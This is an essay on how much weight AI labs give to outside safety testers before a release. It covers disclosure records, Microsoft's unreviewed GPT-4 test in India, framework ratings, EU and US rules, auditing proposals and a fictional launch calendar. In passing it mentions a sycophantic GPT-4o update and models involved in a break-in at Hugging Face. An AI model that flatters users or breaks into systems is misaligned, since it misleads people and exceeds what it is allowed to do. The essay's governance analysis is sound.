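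Google's later practice is better but uneven. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, a separate document on severe risks. Mowshowitz complained that Google did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm even the basic facts. By June 2026 Google had named three outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its framework, Google still commits to involving external parties only "where required or appropriate".

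OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, also in April 2025. According to Fortune, its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This makes some sense, since a model weaker than ones already tested is unlikely to bring a new ability to build weapons. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as frontier, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update, released the same month, did harm through its personality rather than any new capability. By September 2026, OpenAI was documenting lesser releases too. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card the day they came out, and another a week later on dots, its always-on agents.

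Meta changed in a similar way. Its Llama 4 model card was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism, but Meta named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark.

xAI's record is thinner. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date of its last update, August 20, 2025, which doesn't tell a reader what was available to buyers on launch day. The company's testing has since covered more ground. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. But in 2026 xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the first edition of the index. The institute also found no procedure at xAI linking a breached danger threshold to a decision about release. Even if an outside tester showed that Grok had crossed a threshold, xAI's own rules would not require it to do anything.

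### Bing's test in India

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company bypassing a review it had helped create. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before their first release or their use in another product. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that went through them.

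According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, a New Yorker investigation later reported that Microsoft had run an early test of GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance, after OpenAI had advised against it. Users did not know they were taking part. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

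Microsoft's account changed. In 2023, after early testers complained about the chatbot, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4.

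The confirmation establishes which model Microsoft used, but the evidence for what the safety board knew is still the magazine's reporting. If that reporting is right, OpenAI's advice had no effect on the test, even though OpenAI had made the model and shared control of the board. Microsoft's description of the board could still be literally true, because GPT-4 may well have gone through a review at some other point. But someone who read only that description would have thought the review process had worked for GPT-4. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test its models, which at least adds a reviewer that is not a business partner.

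### What the ratings measure

Two independent ratings compare companies systematically, one by what they promise and the other by what they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the promises, scoring twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passage it was based on and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute specific scores.

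Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice among the twelve on each criterion would reach 54%, a "peer ceiling" three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling there was 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not describe a senior executive responsible for risk. An outsider's warning would naturally go to internal auditors or such an executive. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

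Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove bad practice. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes outside evaluation optional, but the company uses many outside evaluators. A promise still has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice before a rushed launch without breaking any rule.

The AI Safety Index is closer to practice. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. Outside testing falls under the risk assessment domain, where three of the six indicators involve outsiders: independent review of the company's own tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked and gave one grade for the whole domain, so outside testing has no separate grade.

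OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral failed. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead of the others, partly for the range of its outside testers. The top grade, C+, falls between a C, which the grading scale describes as "little external input", and a B, which it describes as "limited external review".

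The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. One indicator, outside the risk assessment domain, also reflects the institute's own views by recording whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models well, so the risk assessment grade is a better guide to testing than the overall grade.

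Neither rating measures influence. In the index, a company gets credit for giving independent experts meaningful access before release, but no indicator covers what it did with their findings. A lab could ignore those findings and still do well on that measure.

### How the record misleads

Some gaps in the public record make labs seem more responsive to outsiders' concerns than they are, and others make them seem less responsive. Nobody outside the labs knows how large either distortion is. For example, a lab that fixes 40 of the 100 problems outsiders report before a launch has acted on 40% of them. If it publicises 20 of those fixes and only 5 of the unfixed problems become public, it will seem to have acted on 20 out of 25, or 80%. If it publicises only 5 fixes and testers take 15 unfixed problems to the press, it will seem to have acted on 5 out of 20, or 25%.

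Labs choose what to publish, and this mostly makes outsiders look more influential than they are. Labs and testers both benefit from publicizing a flaw that was fixed, as when OpenAI and Anthropic described the problems that government testers had found in 2025. Neither company has a similar reason to list the findings it set aside. OpenAI's written replies to the gpt-oss reviewers are a rare exception. A company may also prefer to present an outsider's discovery as its own work, which makes outsiders look less influential, but this effect is smaller.

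Most of the case studies also come from labs that consult outsiders, because those labs have consultations to describe. Anyone who took OpenAI's habits as typical of the industry would overestimate how much influence outsiders have at xAI or DeepSeek, which may have no outside testers.

Testers also need permission to discuss what they found before a launch, which again tends to inflate the estimate. The lab can announce advice it followed, but if it ignored the advice, often only the tester has a reason to say so. Bug bounties have the same problem. People in Anthropic's programme may disclose that it exists and that they take part, but not what they found. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5, which offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, put every prompt and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, provided they give notice.

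OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI and UK AISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. This could make an estimate of how often labs act on testers' concerns too high or too low, since the private findings may include warnings a lab ignored or flaws it fixed.

Unreported fixes make the estimate too low. Engineers who retrain a filter after a tester's report don't have to tell anyone. The public learned of the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 only because Altman mentioned them in an interview. Small fixes, which are the most common kind, probably go unreported most often.

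Influence on a lab's judgement of risk can be just as hard to recognise. Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems, and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the experts' results came close to triggering stronger safeguards, or whether they ever could have.

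Disputes leak more often than agreements, which makes labs look less willing to listen. Reporters uncovered both the wellbeing council's vote against adult mode and the Indian test of GPT-4. A meeting at which advisers suggested gentler wording and the product team accepted it is less likely to leak. Leaks partly correct for the labs' selective publishing, but they also make orders, threats and public protests look like the only things that work, because cases in which a private conversation was enough stay hidden.

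Cancelled models distort the estimate further. Withholding a release is the highest grade on the outcome scale, but it is also the easiest outcome to miss because companies seldom announce it. When they do, they tend to still have a use for the model. Anthropic, for example, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but published a system card for it while its Glasswing partners were using the model. Labs also drop models because they are expensive or disappointing, so there are probably not many unannounced cancellations caused by outsiders. But even two or three would be among the most important cases of outside influence, and they would be missing from every comparison.

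## Rules and designs that would give outside advice more weight

Most consultation before a release is voluntary, so a lab can shorten it, skip it or ignore the advice. Since 2025, lawmakers and labs have begun to limit that freedom. The European Union has set the strictest limits, though its rules let labs judge whether some exemptions apply to them.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with it. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies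 with the Act.

The chapter's full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test it for severe risks, including help with weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. There are two exemptions:

- The lab considers the model about as safe as one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin, and the lab must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.
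- The lab searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work, but a lab can account only for the differences it knows about. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have qualified, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and recognised the problem only after launch. The other exemption is a fair response to the shortage of evaluators, but a lab could use it to avoid outside evaluation by setting security conditions that few evaluators can meet.

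The Decoder quotes an early draft that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the EU's AI Office as one possible tester. The final rule on outside testing no longer mentions the office in that role.

The Code also comes close to requiring labs to account for outsiders' influence. A signatory must describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its release decisions, and by what process. Before launch, it must send the AI Office a report on how it decided to go ahead, including whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision. A lab could comply by writing that the input made no difference. The public gets a summary at most, so evaluators may never find out how the lab described their advice.

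Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission needs staff to read the reports. When the drafting experts finished the safety chapter, they urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's staff dramatically, and supported a proposal for 100 people in its AI safety unit.

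### California and New York

State law in the United States relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to involve any.

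The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a leading lab. The law also penalises a company for breaking its published safety framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep promises about outside testing vague.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the Californian law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires companies to get an outsider's approval before releasing a model.

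### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

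1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

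Outside advice often reaches only the managers responsible for a launch, and the reporting line to the board could help with that. But the auditor judges the company's controls, not whether a particular model should be released. In Mascellino's account, the four layers include no requirement to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model until the audit is finished.

In December, the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to hold the first board committee review by that second date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The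 companies have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company that broke the accord would face no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The government could still put pressure on a company by other means, as it did with Anthropic over Fable, but no rule requires it to do so when a company misses an audit.

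Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability can make a lab take a warning seriously without requiring anyone to approve its releases, though courts usually act after the damage is done. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

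AI companies keep making voluntary promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for "human-centred" AI after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### A written reply to every recommendation

The easiest reform would be to require labs to reply in writing to the findings of the testers they invite. Most of these testers never learn what became of their findings, and nobody outside a lab can work out what share of them it acts on. Written replies would address both problems. OpenAI gave them to its gpt-oss reviewers.

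*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to the bodies that write climate standards for companies, similarly calls on them to show how they handled each contribution, "including where feedback has not been incorporated and why".

A lab should reply to an adviser before it releases the model, while the adviser can still object to the reply. The reply should name the person who made the decision and state what evidence would change it. If the lab didn't have to state that evidence, it could answer every concern by saying it had considered the matter carefully. Under this rule, Anthropic's biology testers would have known what score would trigger stronger safeguards.

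The lab could publish a count of the recommendations it received on launch day while withholding the details of any flaw it had not yet fixed. If it reported 40 recommendations, of which it had adopted 25, rejected 10 and kept 5 confidential for now, readers would know more than they do about almost any release so far.

A lab's written refusal to act on a warning would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued the lab. That risk might make managers more careful, but it might also lead them to seek less outside advice. A duty to reply would therefore work best alongside a duty to consult, so that labs couldn't avoid replying by consulting nobody.

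### Time to test and freedom to publish

A minimum access period would prevent a repeat of what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, when Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because it needed more time. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is a sensible starting point. The period should begin when evaluators receive a version close to the release version, and the relevant tests should start again if the lab changes that version substantially. Otherwise a lab could meet the minimum by giving evaluators a version it had already replaced.

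Labs will object to a four-week delay because a competitor may launch first. The delay would be less of a disadvantage if every major lab followed the same rule, and outsiders can shorten it by working while the lab finishes its own tests. But delay harms people who would benefit from a model, including those defending computers against attackers who already have a similar one. This is a good reason to exempt minor updates and to allow a partial launch while the remaining tests continue.

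Evaluators also need to be able to publish their findings, and the EU Code gives some of them this right. After launch, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory can't retaliate against them for publishing if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

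The Code does not set the same publication limit for evaluators who test a model before release, even though they have the best chance of affecting the launch. They must agree to protect confidential information, and contracts like OpenAI's let the company veto publication, so they have the weakest right to speak about the launch.

Every evaluator could have the right to publish a short statement on launch day of which version it tested, how long it had, whether it got the access it asked for, and whether any serious concern remained. Labs would have good reason to worry about a full right to publish before launch, since a report could reveal trade secrets or an unfixed flaw. The narrower right would avoid most of that danger, and the statements wouldn't help an attacker much.

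### Who pays and who checks the auditors

Even an evaluator that has enough time, and permission to publish, can depend on the lab for its next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for dealing with this. Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 report and is now at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. His co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the work well, but their employers might gain from more demand for auditing.

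The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

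Such grades would prevent a lab from presenting a brief check as a thorough one. The September accord calls for an external auditor but doesn't set a level, so a company could present the weakest kind of audit as full compliance. Under the proposal, audit results would also be temporary. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions were no longer met, for example because the lab had changed the model.

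Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a lab. They say alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. One option is a levy on every lab's revenue, paid into a common fund. At a rate of 0.05%, a company with revenue of $20 billion would contribute $10 million and a start-up with $20 million would contribute $10,000. An independent board could then assign the evaluators, so a lab that disliked a report couldn't stop paying or choose someone else.

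That raises the question of who would control the fund. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers pay for and a federal agency supervises. An industry body could pool money and expertise quickly, but the largest firms might write tests that suit their own models and that only they can afford to pass.

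Smaller labs already have a similar complaint about the government's private review framework. Nolan (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, as saying that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Civilian control would make capture by industry easier to notice, though it would not prevent it by itself. Another protection, suggested in the letter on climate standards, is to keep companies from choosing the members who are supposed to represent everyone else.

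Auditors also need oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identified the lack of it as a loophole in the White House accord, though her company sells accredited audits and would benefit from closing the loophole. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

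The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Suppose six labs each release four major models a year, and three evaluation teams spend four weeks on each model. That comes to 288 team-weeks of work. If each team can test for 40 weeks a year, the labs would need more than seven full-time teams, not counting embedded assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their expertise, and warn against growing so fast that quality suffers. There is also little agreement on what to audit against, because Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrower systems.

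### A citizens' panel chosen by lot

Better audits would not address a translator's fear of losing work, because no evaluator measures it. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could consider such concerns. Ireland used one to discuss its ban on abortion. Its 99 members, selected to reflect the population, heard evidence over several weekends and recommended changing the constitution. A parliamentary committee considered their report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The labs' own public exercises have had no comparable procedure for acting on the public's recommendations.

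The question put to the panel has to be narrow enough for the lab to act on the answer. "Should anyone be able to copy a voice with this model, or only people with a verified need?" is a better question than "Is this model safe?" The panel would have to take the specialists' word on whether the model is safe, but it can weigh the likely fraud against the benefits to patients once specialists have described both.

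A small panel can't speak for everyone. If an organiser drew 50 people at random, the chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For a group that makes up 2%, it would be about 36%. Organisers can reserve places to prevent this, but one blind member can't represent all blind people. Panel members also answer to nobody, so a lab should still consult organisations that answer to their members, such as unions and disability groups.

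An independent organiser should prepare the panel's briefing and have opposing experts check it, because a lab that wrote its own could get the answer it wanted. A national panel would leave out most of a global product's users. Panels in several countries would include more of them, though the panels might disagree. The EU Code mentions surveys and community consultations only as examples of how a lab might gather information about risks, so signatories don't have to convene such panels.

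### What drug approval can teach

In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For difficult cases, the agency can consult a committee of outside specialists, which often includes a patient or consumer representative. The members get briefing papers from the company and the agency, hear public comments, and usually vote on set questions in an open meeting. The agency normally follows their advice but doesn't have to.

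How often the FDA agrees with its advisory committees is a poor measure of their influence, and cases of open disagreement are more informative. The agency and its advisers look at the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored every vote. The agency also chooses which drugs to send to a committee and writes the questions.

The best-known recent case is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, relying instead on evidence that it reduced a protein associated with the disease. Three committee members resigned, Congress investigated, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, severely limited coverage. The maker discontinued the drug in 2024.

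The agency gave its approval over the advisers' objections, but it did so publicly, and other institutions could act on what the advisers had said. OpenAI's wellbeing council was just as united against adult mode, but the public learned this only through a leak. AI labs could copy the open vote, fixed questions and conflict-of-interest checks without any new law, and discuss dangerous details in a closed session.

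Most of the FDA's system does not carry over to AI. The FDA is independent of the company that wants to sell the drug, whereas an AI lab takes advice on its own product and then makes the decision itself, like a drug company with an advisory committee but no regulator. A trial can test a drug for its stated use, and the drug stays the same after approval, but a general-purpose model has countless uses and its maker may change it within weeks. A standard drug review takes about ten months, and a lab might replace its model twice in that time.

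AI models can also harm people who never use them, whereas a medicine mostly affects the patients who take it. For example, a person can lose money to a scam that uses a cloned voice without ever having used the model that produced it. An AI committee would therefore need to hear from non-users as well as users.

### Six weeks before a fictional launch

The following calendar shows how these designs could fit together. Fernhill is an invented lab whose new model is good at hacking and biology and can copy voices. An independent fund pays the evaluators, and an outside organiser has already recruited a citizens' panel, because recruitment could take months. Six weeks contain 30 business days, and the evaluators get 20 of them for their main tests.

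| Week | Who takes part | What they are asked | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two evaluators, one for hacking and one for biology | Does the model cross a danger threshold, and do the safeguards hold? | The version supplied, the access given and the thresholds |
| 2 | A disability organisation, an actors' union and a group of banks | How would voice copying help or harm the people you represent? | Their written recommendations |
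| 3 | 50 citizens chosen by lot | Should anyone be able to copy a voice, or only people with a verified need? | The briefing, the vote and the minority's reasons |
| 4 | The evaluators | What did you find, and what should change? | Numbered findings |
| 5 | Fernhill | Which recommendations will you adopt? | A reply to each, with reasons and a named decision-maker |
| 6 | The evaluators, then the independent board committee | Do the repairs work, and should the launch go ahead? | New test results and the committee's decision |

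By the end of week 5, the register might contain these entries:

| Recommendation | Fernhill's reply |
|---|---|
| Hacking evaluator: block a jailbreak that worked in 30 of 200 attempts | Accepted. Fernhill retrains the filter, and the evaluator will repeat the test in week 6. |
| Biology evaluator: allow ten more business days, because Fernhill changed the model in week 3 | Accepted in part. The model will launch with advanced biology blocked until the tests are finished. |
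| Citizens' panel, by 34 votes to 16: limit voice copying to people with a verified need | Accepted for six months, after which a new panel will look at the evidence. |
| Actors' union: pay the performers whose recordings trained the voices | Rejected for this release. Fernhill disputes that it owes payment, and a named executive will meet the union within 60 days. |

The union loses and may have good reason to be angry, but it has a refusal it can quote, a person to hold responsible and a date. If Fernhill had also refused the biology evaluator's request, the board committee would have had to approve that refusal, and the evaluator could have reported it on launch day.

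Week 5 is the weak point in this calendar because a serious finding could easily take longer to fix than the schedule allows. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build a new classifier for Fable and get the government's controls lifted. Fernhill should therefore not announce a launch date until the committee has met in week 6. If it has already promised customers and investors a date, the evaluators can still improve a filter, but Fernhill is very unlikely to follow their advice to wait.
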